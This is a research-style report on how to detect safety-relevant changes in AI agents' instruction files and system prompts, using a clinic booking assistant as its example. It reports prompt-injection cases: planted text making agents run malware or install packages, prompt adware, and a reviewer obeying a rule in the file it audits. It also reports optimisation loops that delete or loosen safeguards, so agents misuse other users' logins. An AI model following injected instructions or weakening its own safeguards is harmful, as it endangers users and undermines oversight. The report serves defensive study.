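| Conciseness | Is it wordy or duplicated? | 2.5% | 1.8% |
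| Specificity | Is it too vague to act on? | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| Completeness | Is something missing? | 24.6% | 5.4% |
| Discoverability | Will the agent load the rule when it applies? | 3.2% | 2.5% |
| Wrong mechanism | Should a program enforce this instead? | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Security | Does it allow something unsafe? | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| Scope or placement | Is it in the wrong file? | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Audience fit | Is it meant for a person, not the agent? | 1.2% | 0.3% |
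| Triviality | Does it add anything useful? | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| Overreach | Should the rule exist at all? | 3.9% | 0.2% |

Human reviewers asked most often about missing text, while AI reviewers asked most often about formatting. Many of the AI comments were about things a reader can check against another file, such as a version number that doesn't match the project's settings. People were much more likely than AI reviewers to ask whether a rule was worth having. For example, one person asked whether the project really wanted AI agents to use a particular programming feature.

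No category covers changes to which goal takes priority. "Scope" here refers to putting a rule in the wrong file or folder, so it doesn't cover candidate C. An objection to letting the booking assistant answer health questions would probably count as overreach. Candidate B is harder to place. It might fall under consistency if the reviewer compared it with the clinic's policy, or under completeness if the reviewer noticed that the ranking sentence was missing.

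The lack of a category for priority changes doesn't prove that they are rare. Reviewers may have seen few of them, or may have read them without noticing. The categories are also somewhat fuzzy, with an average agreement between coders of κ = 0.72, and the less common ones are based on few comments.

Both people and AI reviewed 139 pull requests in which an AI had written or helped write the instruction file. In 109 of these (78%), a person raised at least one substantive concern that the AI reviewer had missed. The comparison doesn't measure how often the AI raised something that the people had missed.

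### Three agents and 1,912 human concerns

AI reviewers on GitHub may concentrate on formatting because that is how projects set them up. Yang and colleagues built a benchmark from the human comments to test what the AI reviewers could do when asked directly for a review. Two people checked each concern against the project's files, the replies to the comment and any later edits by the author. They kept 1,962 concerns from 468 pull requests.

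The researchers then ran three coding agents on 446 of those pull requests, which contained 1,912 of the concerns. (The paper gives the number left out as 12, but 468 minus 446 is 22.) The agents were OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each ran its ordinary review function once and could see the pull request's title and description, as well as the whole project before and after the change. Two people judged the results, counting a concern as found only if they could quote a passage in which the agent raised the same concern in the same direction.

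| Human concerns | Number | OpenCode | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,912 | 75 (3.9%) | 62 (3.2%) | 25 (1.3%) |
| Completeness | 648 | 27 (4.2%) | 22 (3.4%) | 5 (0.8%) |
| Consistency | 111 | 8 (7.2%) | 2 (1.8%) | 0 |
| Overreach | 98 | 5 (5.1%) | 5 (5.1%) | 1 (1.0%) |
| Scope or placement | 94 | 3 (3.2%) | 0 | 0 |
| Triviality | 146 | 0 | 1 (0.7%) | 0 |

Together, the three agents found 132 concerns, or 6.9%. In 347 of the 446 pull requests, none of them found a single one.

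The missed concerns were substantive. Authors acted on 71% of the concerns that all three agents missed, where the outcome was known, and on 55% of those that an agent caught. The researchers used the author's response as one sign that a concern was valid, which raises both percentages but doesn't obviously explain the gap between them.

Yang and colleagues describe judgements about whether a rule belongs in the file as a near-total blind spot, because the best agent found only 2.2% of the concerns about scope, audience fit, triviality and overreach. Triviality pulled the group's average down, while OpenCode and Claude Code did slightly better on overreach than on concerns in general. Five hits out of 98 is still a very poor result, and too few to rank the categories with any confidence. But overreach wasn't the worst of the four, and it is probably the most relevant to someone interested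 in priority changes.

The experiment doesn't establish the paper's other conclusion, that the low ceiling comes from the task rather than from any one model. It used one run per agent and a general review function, and it didn't try a prompt written for instruction files. Of Codex's 446 reviews, 141 were shorter than 600 characters, which suggests that it often barely engaged with the text. A more specific prompt is an obvious next test, and the researchers recommend designing reviewers specifically for these files.

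Sometimes an agent endorsed what a person had objected to. One instruction file mentioned a folder that didn't exist, and OpenCode praised the file for describing the folder structure correctly. In another of the paper's examples, Codex and Claude Code both told an author that Java 25 was the latest long-term-support version, although a person had confirmed the file's reference to Java 21. The paper treats Java 25 as an invention. This example is weaker, because Java 25 became a long-term-support release in September 2025 and the agents may have judged an older file by later facts.

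### How far the scores apply to a comparator

The agents behind the 3.9% figure were free to comment on anything, whereas a comparator has to answer one question about priorities. Anand's experiment with code showed that the choice of question can matter more than the choice of model. The 3.9% is therefore not the share of bad instruction edits a comparator would catch, and 96.1% is not its miss rate.

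The benchmark also gives no credit for valid concerns that the human reviewers didn't raise, which makes its scoring too strict for the clinic's purpose. Suppose a person reviews candidate B and comments only that the nurse's telephone number is missing, while an agent comments only that urgent patients now have to wait until the schedule is full. The agent has found the more serious problem, but it scores zero. The scores also don't show how many of the agents' other comments were right.

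Many cases also had no earlier version to compare. In 67.1% of the pull requests, instruction text was only added. Some of those additions may have gone into existing files, as the clinic's "later override" would, but most of the changed files in the study were new. A comparator could have worked on the around 1,500 files that had an earlier version, but the paper doesn't give separate results for them.

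Yang and colleagues contrast their scores with results from studies of ordinary code review. In one of those studies, single tools found 20% to 32% of the known problems. The studies used different benchmarks and scoring rules, so the gap is only suggestive.

The study is direct evidence against the common shortcut of using a coding agent's ordinary review in place of review by a person who knows the project. If a comparator passes a bad edit, a human reviewer is unlikely to catch it, because most of these edits never get a proper human review.

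### A reviewer that obeys the file under review

A coding agent normally adds the contents of any instruction file in the project folder to its own instructions. When it reviews a pull request, it usually works in a copy of the project that already includes the proposed changes. If the pull request changes the instruction file, the new version is therefore already part of the agent's instructions when it evaluates the change.

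Suppose a colleague adds this line to the instruction file for the clinic's coding agents: "In reviews, mention only errors that stop the program from running." The rule is a reasonable way to reduce fussy comments about code. But an agent that follows it while reviewing the edit that added it will have nothing to report, because a sentence in an instruction file rarely stops a program from running. The colleague may not have intended this, but someone who did could write a more specific rule, such as one that describes all changes to the file as already approved.

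Yang and colleagues report that reviewers obeyed the rules they were auditing "in several cases" but give no rate, so it's unclear how much this contributed to the low scores.

A comparator can avoid most of the problem if it runs outside the project folder, where no instruction file loads automatically. Its prompt should present both versions as quoted material to judge, not follow. If it needs background on the project, the approved version is a safer source than the candidate. Quoting isn't a complete defence, because models can still act on text they are supposed to examine. ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity* describes a demonstration in which text planted in a software library led Claude Code and Codex to run a malicious program during a security review. A comparator doesn't need to run programs, and if it can't, a hostile candidate could at worst cause a wrong verdict.

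### How often real edits change priorities

Nobody seems to have counted how many real edits change a priority, but two studies of real prompts give some idea of the range.

*Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,262 changed prompts from 243 Python projects, with changes up to August 2024. The prompts were part of ordinary software and often did a single job, such as choosing a link from a list of search results. They are older and simpler than a current coding agent's instructions, so the figures are best treated as historical. One changed prompt could contain several kinds of edit, and the researchers labelled 1,463 edits in total.

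| Kind of edit | Share |
|---|---|
| Adds an instruction, example or other component | 30.1% |
| Changes the meaning of an existing component | 25.5% |
| Removes a component | 8.8% |
| Rephrases without changing the meaning | 17.4% |
| Changes the formatting | 7.9% |
| Corrects spelling or grammar | 4.9% |
| Replaces some text with a variable | 2.3% |
| Reorders the existing components | 2.0% |
| Unclear | 1.1% |

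About a third of the edits only rephrased, reformatted, corrected or reordered the text. Most of those would preserve the meaning, although reordering can change an instruction's priority if position matters.

The 942 additions, changes of meaning and removals are harder to interpret. Only two altered the prompt's core task, and 30 altered the role it gave the model. The largest group, 569 edits, affected what the researchers call "considerations", which are specific instructions and constraints on how to do the task. This category would include both a rule such as "pass urgent patients to a nurse" and a note about naming a database column correctly.

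Priority changes make up about 0.1% of the labelled edits if only changes to the core task count, and 39% if every change to a consideration counts too. The true share is presumably somewhere between, but that range is too wide to be much help in predicting the number of useful warnings. The labels are also uncertain, since the two coders' sets of labels overlapped by 65% on average in a check on 65 prompts.

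The mix of edits within a single change is more useful for designing tests. The most common combination was a new consideration with some rephrasing, so a realistic test edit should include both. For example, it could reword the whole Priorities section without changing its meaning and add one exception to the nurse rule. Tests that contain only a clean one-phrase change are probably easier than the real task in this respect.

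Programmers' descriptions of their changes would be little help in finding the important edits. Of the 931 messages programmers attached to these changes, only 204 mentioned the prompt, and 142 of those were as vague as "Update prompts".

Tafreshipour and colleagues also ran something close to a prompt-based comparator. A language model compared the old and new versions of each prompt to find the changes, then checked whether each one contradicted the rest of the prompt. It flagged 205 changes. Two of the researchers read them all and confirmed 15 as inconsistent, or about 7% of the flags.

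Eight of the 15 confirmed cases were contradictions between instructions, and the rest were problems with structure or format. One prompt had an instruction to write code in chunks of 150 lines but ended with a request for "the next 400 lines". Another had an instruction that chapters should not be short, followed later by "Keep it short!"

If those 15 were the only inconsistent changes, the model's false alarm rate was about 15%. People had to discard more than nine in ten of its warnings. The researchers don't report checking the changes the model passed, so its miss rate is unknown. The question also differed from the clinic's, because a search for contradictions would pass candidate B. The result is still useful as a rare example of a language model comparing real pairs of prompts.

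A search for contradictions is likely to produce many warnings in long system prompts. Patsakis and colleagues found both language about being concise and language about being thorough in 286 of their 407 prompts. They point out that this doesn't prove a contradiction, because the two instructions may apply to different situations.

Their study also suggests that the rate of priority changes depends on whether it is measured per edit or per release. Across nine releases of Anthropic's published prompts for its Opus models, an average of 1,424 words were added or removed at each step, with a net growth of 585. The turnover for Sonnet was similar. The five published Claude prompts that the researchers examined most closely averaged 3,080 words, so a release can rewrite a large part of the text, even though a replaced word counts twice. Such a release has many more chances to change a priority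 than the small edits that Paixão and colleagues recorded in coding agents. Priority changes could therefore be rare per edit and common per release, but word counts alone can't confirm this.

Leaked prompts would give a misleading measure of how much the instructions changed. In a series of leaked Claude prompts from a similar period, turnover averaged 15,049 words per step, more than ten times the official figure. Patsakis and colleagues attribute this to instability in the leaks and warn against treating them as a history of what Anthropic deployed. If one leak includes the tool instructions and the next omits them, a comparator would report a large deletion that may never have happened.

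### How real changes came to light

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, started bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. Users noticed because the replies were so strange. xAI then announced that someone had bypassed its review process and changed Grok's prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic.

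xAI could have compared the two versions, but outsiders couldn't, because the company began publishing Grok's prompts only after the incident. A comparator inside the review process wouldn't have helped, since the editor avoided that process altogether. It would have had to check the live prompt against the approved one.

Grok posted antisemitic messages in July 2025, and users again noticed the behaviour first. xAI removed the published prompt's instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. This time anybody could compare the text before and after the removal.

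That comparison might have led people to the wrong text. xAI later blamed other instructions, which an update to the surrounding code had put into use for about 16 hours. They told the bot not to worry about offending people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. According to xAI, these lines led the bot to ignore its core values in some cases to write an engaging reply. That is a reprioritisation, although none of the lines ranks one goal above another. To detect it, a comparator would have needed the text that reached the model and would have had to infer that matching the tone of an extremist post conflicts with the bot's other instructions.

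In November 2026, the security company Check Point found a less obvious change made by Haiou, a package of prompts and settings designed to get around Codex's safety restrictions (Drimel, 2026, *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk*). Haiou also altered the agent's global instructions so that a greeting such as "hello" could trigger an advertisement for an outside AI service. The researchers discovered this because they examined what the package changed on the computer, as well as whether it defeated the restrictions. They found no theft of company data and no sign that the advertised service was malicious.

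A user who had saved a copy of the global instructions would have had both versions, and comparing their hashes would have shown that the file had changed. The right verdict on priorities is also "changed", because the agent now has the goal of promoting a product. El Comercio's *‘Prompt Adware’, la nueva amenaza de seguridad empresarial* reports that Check Point recommends monitoring global instruction and configuration files for changes. But a reader couldn't have predicted every agent's response from the text alone. In Drimel's account, Claude Code recognised an attempted injection and declined to follow it.

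Sometimes no earlier version exists. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes an AGENTS.md file on a customer's computer, disguised as ordinary engineering guidelines. It was discovered when security software blocked the malicious package it told the agent to install. Nobody knew how the file had got there. A comparator should treat an unexpected new instruction file as a reason to alert a person, and never as a file with no changes.

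Anthropic publishes Claude's prompts, so outsiders such as the programmer Simon Willison can compare versions and find changes without waiting for the chatbot to misbehave. But the published texts may be incomplete. Patsakis and colleagues matched five of them with leaked prompts for the same models, and the leaked files were 6.6 times as long on average. Most of the extra text concerned tools. The leaks are unverified, but if they are roughly accurate, an outsider who compares the published prompts can't see changes to most of the instructions.

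These cases are a poor guide to how often priorities change. People noticed Grok's new instructions because the replies caused a scandal, and Haiou's because researchers were already analyzing the package. An edit like candidate B could go unnoticed because the conversations would be polite and plausible, even though some patients would reach a nurse later than they should have.

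## Tests of behaviour under the old and new instructions

Running the clinic's assistant under both versions of its instructions can show whether candidate B delays patients in practice, which reading the text can't establish. But this comparison can miss the deletion of an important safeguard.

### Running the comparison

Suppose the clinic wants to test candidate E, which deletes the nurse rule. It writes 40 messages from patients with urgent symptoms and fixes everything else that could affect the outcome, such as the model, its settings, the open slots and the nurse's availability. It then runs every message under both versions and records whether the patient reached a nurse before the assistant booked anything. The results come in pairs, one pair per message. These numbers are invented:

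| | Nurse first under E | Nurse not first under E |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse first under the reference version | 30 | 7 |
| Nurse not first under the reference version | 1 | 2 |

The reference version succeeds on 37 messages and E on 31. In 32 pairs the two versions did equally well or badly, so only the other eight help to tell them apart. If the versions were equally reliable, each of those eight pairs would be as likely to favour one version as the other. McNemar's exact test gives the probability that at least seven of the eight would go against E by luck:

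> *p* = (8 + 1) / 2⁸ = 9 / 256 ≈ 0.035

There are eight ways for exactly seven pairs to go against E and one way for all eight to do so. The *p*-value is below the usual limit of 0.05, so the clinic has reasonable evidence that E makes handovers less reliable. If the split had been six to one, *p* would have been 0.063, which is above the limit.

The clinic should also run each message several times, because a model can respond differently to identical input. Even when So and colleagues set their models' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, repeated runs agreed only 78% to 90% of the time. When they compared a set of instructions with an unchanged copy, accepting any higher total favoured the copy in 40% of comparisons, while a paired significance test favoured it in 1.3%. Repeated runs of one message don't count as extra messages, though, since they all test the same situation.

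The result holds only for the inputs and the model in the test. If a nurse is free in all 40 conversations, candidate D will probably look harmless, because the assistant never needs the "where practical" exception. Even a perfect result leaves room for doubt. If no failure occurs in *k* independent cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as

> 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*)

at the 95% confidence level, which is 9.5% for 30 cases.

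A model's default behaviour can also hide an edit to its instructions. So and colleagues tested this with a simulated shop's customer service agent, whose policy told it to ask customers for confirmation before changing anything. After they deleted that sentence, the agent still asked before all 136 changes it made. As with candidate E, the correct verdict on the text is still "changed", and a model with different defaults might stop asking.

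### When behaviour changes and the meaning doesn't

Behaviour can also change between prompts that a text comparator would correctly label "same". Hedderich, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What's the Difference?*, gave a language model 500 opinion questions in three layouts. About half of the answers disagreed with the stated opinion when the prompt had a line break between its parts or extra spaces, compared with 92% when it had a double bar as the separator.

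The layout also affected the style of the answers. In the version with extra spaces, 12% of answers included a counterpoint introduced by "However, note", compared with 3% and 1% in the other two versions. Hedderich and colleagues also cite Mizrahi and colleagues, who tested 20 models on 39 tasks in 2024 and found that paraphrasing the instructions made the results unstable.

None of these experiments tested which of two conflicting goals a model follows, so they are only indirect evidence about the bulleted version of the clinic's rules. The models are also fairly old, and a newer one may be less sensitive to separators, so the clinic would have to test its own model.

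### Choosing the inputs

An average over many inputs can hide worse results on some of them. Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, ran a coding agent on 500 reported software problems before and after edits its developers had made to its prompts. One edit replaced a strict text format for commands with ordinary tool calls and dropped several formatting rules. After this edit, the share of problems solved rose from 37.8% to 62.4%, but the agent did worse on 12 of the researchers' 60 groups of problems.

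They call these groups slices. A good slice contains problems that the old version either mostly solved or mostly failed, and that the agent worked on in a similar way. The researchers measure this similarity with ten signals from the agent's logs, such as how much time it spends on testing and whether its edits concentrate on one file. A search program then tries many groupings to find a good compromise between these aims. In that experiment, the slices held between 5 and 17 problems.

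After an edit, CASPER runs only one to four problems from each slice under the new version. It then ranks the slices by how likely they are to have got worse, based on changes in failures and in how the agent works. According to Muse and colleagues, this ranking was more effective than a random order at finding the worsened slices. The ranking is useful when there isn't enough time or money to run every problem.

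Some of the 12 worsened slices probably look worse only because of random variation. One extra failure was enough for a slice to count as worse, and a slice in which the old version solved everything can't improve.

Another of the developers' edits renamed the submit command and told the agent to submit its work only after it had finished all reading, editing and testing. The share of problems the agent solved fell from 56.4% to 50.6%. A text comparator could reasonably treat most of that edit as a clarification, so this is a realistic case where a behavioural test can detect a change that a text comparison might miss.

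The clinic can apply this idea without a search program by grouping its test messages according to the rule they test. For example, it could have one group for urgent patients when slots are open, another for urgent patients when the nurse is busy, and a third for questions about medicines. If it reports each group's results separately, five delayed handovers will be easy to see even when a hundred bookings go smoothly.

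### Summarising the differences

Counting a yes-or-no outcome can miss changes that nobody at the clinic thought to measure. Hedderich and colleagues developed a method called Spotlight to find such changes. It collects many outputs under each version and looks for sets of words that appear systematically more often under one of them. For candidate D, it might find that "nurse" and "now" are more common under the reference version, and "Thursday" and "slot" under D. A person then reads the outputs that contain those words.

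The researchers tested the method on differences they had planted. In one test, half the doctors in one group of stories were men, and the share in the other group varied from 60% to 90%. The program they chose for finding patterns missed the difference at 60% and found it at every higher share. At 80%, it missed the difference with ten stories per group but found it with 50. It found longer phrases less reliably and often returned only part of one.

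People find it hard to spot differences between groups of texts without help. In one study, 50 participants each compared two groups of ten short texts. Fewer than 60% noticed that the doctors' gender differed between the groups, and only 25% noticed that the farms grew different crops. In the farm texts, 54% also reported differences that were just random variation. Participants did better when they saw the word patterns, especially at noticing the different crops.

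Spotlight would be a poor test for candidate B because its patterns ignore word order. A conversation in which the assistant calls the nurse and then fills a slot can contain the same words as one in which it fills the slot first. Hedderich and colleagues list sequence order among the effects they haven't tested. To test for B, the clinic should record which action came first.

### Four safeguards that overlap

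Behavioural tests work less well when several instructions prevent the same harm, a problem So and colleagues studied in two simulated environments. In AppWorld, an agent uses apps on a person's behalf and keeps notes that include login details. In the trap tasks, the note for the app it needs contains another user's working login. In OpsSim, the agent clears out old computer records, and its notes include a shortcut that would also delete a record still in use. Ordinary programs check for harm in both environments, so the results don't depend on a language model's judgement.

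Each environment starts with four written safeguards:

| AppWorld | OpsSim |
|---|---|
| AUTH: label every note with its owner's name | SCOPE: touch only the records that the request covers |
| VERIFY: use a noted login only if it matches the requester's own | CONFIRM: ask the owner before deleting |
| PROFILE: after logging in, check whose account it is | LEASTPRIV: use administrator rights only after a permission error |
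| CAUTION: use only the requester's logins | DRYRUN: do a trial run before any deletion by pattern |

Four safeguards that can each be present or absent give 16 combinations. The researchers measured the harm under all of them. In AppWorld, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the agent's model, these were some of the results on the trap tasks:

| Safeguards present | Runs with misuse of another user's login |
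|---|---|
| All four | 0% |
| AUTH alone | 0% |
| VERIFY alone | 0.8% |
| VERIFY and CAUTION | 2.5% |
| PROFILE and CAUTION | 5.8% |
| CAUTION alone | 16.7% |
| PROFILE alone | 41.7% |
| None | 69.2% |

So and colleagues call a combination of instructions "protected" if it causes harm in at most 5% of runs. A deletion is "masked" if the instructions are protected both before and after it. For example, deleting AUTH from a version that contains AUTH, VERIFY and CAUTION raises misuse from 0% to 2.5%, which is still within the limit, so the deletion is masked.

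The margin measures what this deletion takes away. It is the smallest number of further deletions that would leave the instructions unprotected:

> *m*(*T*) = min { |*T* \ *T*′| : *T*′ ⊆ *T*, *h*(*T*′) > 0.05 }

Here *T* is the current set of safeguards, *T*′ is the set that remains after some deletions, and *h* is the rate of harm. With AUTH, VERIFY and CAUTION in place, no single deletion raises misuse above 5%, but deleting both AUTH and VERIFY raises it to 16.7%, so the margin is 2. Once AUTH is gone, deleting VERIFY is enough to raise misuse to 16.7%, so the margin is 1. The masked deletion of AUTH therefore halved the margin, although it hardly changed the measured harm.

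The full set of four also barely reaches a margin of 2. Without AUTH and VERIFY, the remaining pair causes misuse in 5.8% of runs, and a limit of 10% would have given a margin of 3. PROFILE requires an account check, which the checking program counts as misuse if the agent is already in the wrong account. This makes PROFILE look weaker than it is.

### A safe result that depended on the model

Most of the study consists of 411 improvement loops, in which a program repeatedly proposes an edit and an acceptance gate decides whether to keep it. In 393 of them, every proposed edit deleted one safeguard, chosen at random. A typical loop had eight rounds, and in each round the gate compared the old and new versions on 40 tasks, about four of which were traps. So and colleagues tried ten rules for the gate.

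In one AppWorld loop, the gate rejected any deletion that caused new misuse on the batch's trap tasks. It still accepted the deletion of PROFILE, then AUTH, then CAUTION, before rejecting the deletion of VERIFY five times. The final instructions had a harm rate of 0.025 (one run in 40) with the model used in the loop, and 0.575 with a weaker model, Qwen3-30B.

VERIFY alone was enough for DeepSeek, but for Qwen3-30B it was no better than having no safeguards. In one set of tests, misuse occurred in 60% of Qwen3-30B's runs either way. Qwen3-30B depended mainly on AUTH, which the gate had allowed the loop to delete because VERIFY masked the effect of removing it.

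Qwen3-30B solved only about 5% of the ordinary AppWorld tasks, so few people would choose it for this job. Given the same instructions, two stronger models misused a login in at most 5% of runs. The experiment therefore shows that one model's good results may not carry over to another, but not that changing models is usually dangerous.

The next table compares five of the gate rules in AppWorld, with six loops each.

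| The gate accepts a deletion if | Loops that became unprotected | Average final margin | Misuse under Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new version solves more tasks | 5 | 0.33 | 48% |
| It also causes no new misuse on the batch's trap tasks | 1 | 0.83 | 40% |
| It solves more tasks and passes a separate audit of 120 trap runs | 0 | 1.17 | 21% |
| It solves more tasks and stays protected without any one remaining safeguard | 0 | 1.33 | 4% |
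| Its gain in solved tasks is statistically significant | 0 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

A handful of trap tasks will rarely reveal a masked deletion. When new harm occurs in 1.6% of runs, four traps would show it in only about 6% of comparisons. The larger audit prevented unprotected results, but in five of six loops it left instructions that were one deletion away from failure. Testing the new version with each safeguard removed in turn preserved more protection, because it measures what would happen if another safeguard failed.

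The significance test did best in this table because deleting safeguards in AppWorld brought little real benefit. Without the test, most deletions passed by luck. Two other published gates, SAGE and PACE, also check whether an apparent gain is real. But the significance test is so strict that it accepted a genuine improvement of 7.5 percentage points only 8% of the time.

Rejecting edits for any visible failure doesn't solve the problem either. The gradual damage in *HarnessX* passed a gate that allows two attempts and rejects any edit that loses even one previously solved task. However, the system stores an earlier version to return to with every accepted edit.

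### Why a larger test can delete more safeguards

In So and colleagues' experiments, using more test cases helped a gate remove safeguards that made the agent less successful at its tasks, even though more cases normally make a comparison more reliable.

CONFIRM, the safeguard that required an agent to wait for confirmation from a record's owner, is a good example. In some cases the researchers arranged for the owner not to answer, so an agent that waited failed the task, while an agent without CONFIRM went ahead and succeeded. Deleting the safeguard therefore improved performance on ordinary tasks where nothing needed protecting.

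The exact test explains the effect of batch size. If every difference favours the new version, the gate needs at least five differences, because 1/2⁵ is 0.031 and 1/2⁴ is 0.063. If CONFIRM causes failure in 15% of tasks, a batch of 20 contains about three of those tasks, which is too few, and a batch of 40 contains about six. Consistent with this, all six loops stayed protected with 20 tasks per batch and became unprotected with 40.

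Batches of 120 tasks led to the deletion of safeguards that reduced task success even less. When CONFIRM reduced task success by only about 3% or 8%, five of six loops became unprotected at each level. With batches of 40 tasks, none became unprotected at 3% and one did at 8%. The larger batches repeated tasks from a pool of 60, and counting each task once would have reversed four of the ten accepted deletions. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than the exact reduction in task success at which protection fails.

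A clinic that judged edits by the number of filled slots would have the same problem. The nurse rule does leave some slots unfilled, so a bigger test would give the clinic stronger evidence for deleting it. A significance test makes it less likely that a chance difference is mistaken for a real one, but it can't correct a score that leaves out patients' safety.

### Rules that loosened from within

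Planted deletions are useful for studying gates, but a language model that edits freely makes different changes. In 18 further loops, DeepSeek rewrote the AppWorld instructions, usually to reduce the resources needed to follow them. It seldom deleted a whole safeguard, and more often added conditions to one or removed some of its steps.

The original PROFILE rule told the agent to check the account after every login. One proposed rewrite told it to check "only when you used a note whose owner is uncertain or not clearly you". With no other safeguard present, the agent misused a login in 63% of trap runs under the rewrite and 38% under the original. The rewrite defeats the purpose of the rule because the agent checks only when it already suspects a problem.

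The researchers examined ten edits to safety text that the gates had accepted, including some from loops with a stricter test for weakened safeguards. Seven of the edits loosened a check. The ten edits raised success on new tasks by an average of 7.5 percentage points, so the gates were selecting for a real gain.

A text comparator could have caught these edits, because the relevant sentence differs between the two versions. The edits use the same methods as the clinic's subordinating condition and new exception. In a similar comparison, So and colleagues had a language model report whether each edit made any of the four safeguards weaker than in the previous version. Applied afterwards, its verdicts would have blocked all seven of the accepted edits that loosened a check and passed the other three.

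The judge would have blocked 27 of the 29 edits that loosened a check, out of 42 proposed edits to safety text. This is the closest so far to a direct test of a prompt-based comparator on an AI system's own instructions. The 7% miss rate looks encouraging, but another language model labelled most of the edits, and people confirmed only the labels for the ten accepted ones. The judge was also given in advance the four safeguards that mattered.

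The judge did much worse on edits from GEPA, a widely available program that improves prompts automatically. GEPA rewrote the AppWorld login rules 45 times, and the judge flagged 17 of the rewrites as weaker. The researchers read those 17 and found only two that loosened a check. Another 13 had replaced VERIFY with a stricter rule. Flagging those 13 is arguably correct if the comparator is meant to detect any change in priorities, but it should pass them if it is meant to detect weaker safeguards. The clinic would have to decide which kind of change it wants to detect before it could count the errors.

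### Unchanged rules and a new instruction

GEPA's final versions of the instructions are a harder test for text checks. So and colleagues ran GEPA three times and rewarded it only for solving tasks. It could edit four parts of the instructions: the heading above the agent's notes, the template for each note, the login rules and a list of tips. All three final versions kept the login rules word for word, and none caused misuse under DeepSeek.

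Two of GEPA's three final versions of the instructions led Qwen3-30B to misuse logins, one in 2 of 40 runs and the other in 5 of 40. The third was identical to the original instructions, which caused no misuse in 80 runs. In both changed versions, GEPA had turned the note template into an order to log in. One read, "Use these exact credentials to authenticate to {app} as {owner} whenever needed". DeepSeek still followed the login rules, while Qwen3-30B, the weaker model, sometimes followed the note.

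The five bad runs came from only three tasks, and a test that counts tasks instead of runs gives *p* = 0.125. In their paper, So and colleagues call the result a case study, and they didn't test which of GEPA's changes caused the misuse.

A comparator that read only the safety rules would have found no change, because their text was the same. A comparator that searched the complete instructions, as the prompt for finding later overrides does, could have detected that the template now tells the agent to use a login that the rules may forbid. Nobody tested such a prompt on these versions. The study's judge, which was given the four safeguards, marked all of them as intact in both harmful versions.

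Freezing the safety text leaves the same gap. In four of the free-editing loops, the researchers restored the login rules and the notes' owner labels after every edit. The final versions led to misuse in none of the runs under DeepSeek and 1.9% of those under Qwen3-30B. However, one of them had gained a tip that discouraged "extra profile/account checks". The tip was outside the frozen text, so a hash of that text would still have matched.

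### Checking that a safeguard still works

As So and colleagues describe it, the "semantic floor" proposed by Kumar, Talreja and Jha in 2026 checks whether an edited safety gate still behaves like a reference gate, not just whether it is present. For the clinic, this could mean running a fixed set of urgent cases through both the approved and edited nurse rules and requiring the same handovers from each.

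Such a check could catch the rewritten PROFILE rule, unless the other safeguards hid the difference during the test. It is less useful against masked deletions. For AppWorld, So and colleagues calculated what would happen if a gate required only that each new version stay protected as a whole. After 64 rounds of proposed deletions, the instructions would still be safe under DeepSeek, but the expected margin would be 1 and the expected rate of misuse under Qwen3-30B would be 34%. These figures are projected from measured results for a simplified version of the idea, so they don't show how well Kumar and colleagues' own check performs.

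Testing each safeguard's absence doesn't fully solve the problem either. The gate that did this let the free editor weaken VERIFY in all three loops tested. In OpsSim, the gate protected the instructions but reduced task success by 35 percentage points because it blocked the deletion of safeguards that hindered the task.

### Failed predictions and other limits

So and colleagues recorded 177 predictions before running the tests. Of these, 113 held, 49 failed, 9 held in part and 6 could not be scored. Only seven of the 14 tests behind the main claims came out as predicted. None of the misses reversed a claim, but some were large. The researchers had expected a gate that checked for new harm to protect every loop when the safeguards didn't overlap, but five of six loops became unprotected. Each batch had so few trap tasks that the gate often didn't encounter the one kind of trap that a deleted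 safeguard had blocked.

The explanation that luck drove most deletions in AppWorld also came later. The researchers had predicted that the deletions there would bring real gains, but the effect did not appear in a second sample. They made their predictions about GEPA after seeing related results. Their predictions about batch size are stronger evidence because they made them before running the loops, and all of them were correct.

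The study covers two environments, each with one kind of harm and four safeguards. Most of its edits were planted deletions, so it doesn't show how often ordinary editing removes protection. The effect also occurs only when the model wouldn't avoid the harm anyway, and in three other test settings strong models avoided the harms without written safeguards. The study still supports a narrower, practical conclusion for the clinic, which is that a behavioural test can't prove an overlapping rule is unnecessary.

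The table below shows which method could detect various edits, assuming that the text check reads correctly and the model generally follows its instructions.

| Visible to | Edit | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Candidate B, tested with urgent patients while slots are open | The new wording delays the nurse, and the assistant does too | Inferred |
| Both | An account check that applies only when the agent is suspicious, tested without the other safeguards | The condition is new, and misuse rises | Measured for behaviour by So and colleagues |
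| Text check only | Candidate D, if a nurse is free in every test | No test reaches the exception | Inferred |
| Text check only | A deleted safeguard, while another still works | The current model causes almost no new harm | Measured for behaviour by So and colleagues |
| Behavioural test only | A double bar in place of a line break | The meaning is the same, but the answers shift | Measured for behaviour by Hedderich and colleagues |
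| Behavioural test only | Different program code that selects another prompt file, if the text check reads only the files | Neither file has changed | Inferred |
| Neither | GEPA's new note template, if the text check reads only the safety rules and the tests use only the current model | The rules are identical, and the current model still obeys them | Behaviour measured by So and colleagues |
| Neither | A symptom removed from a linked list, if the text check doesn't open the link and no test patient has that symptom | Neither method encounters the change | Inferred |

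## What evidence would show that a comparator is reliable

The comparison of methods above assumes that the text check reads both versions correctly. The clinic can test that assumption only on edits whose correct verdicts it already knows, and the test has to include enough of these edits to reveal rare mistakes.

### Building the test set

Each planted edit should change one priority and nothing else. Candidate B is a poor test edit because a comparator that detects only the deleted ranking sentence would also get full credit for detecting the delay.

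Every planted edit also needs a matching edit that preserves the meaning, in the same part of the text and of about the same length. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) automates a similar design for models that grade ordinary answers. It generates altered answers that should reverse the grade, and paraphrases and formatting changes that should not change it, then validates them before giving them to the judge. A clinic could generate edits the same way, but a person should confirm each one, since a model paraphrasing a rule may weaken its "must".

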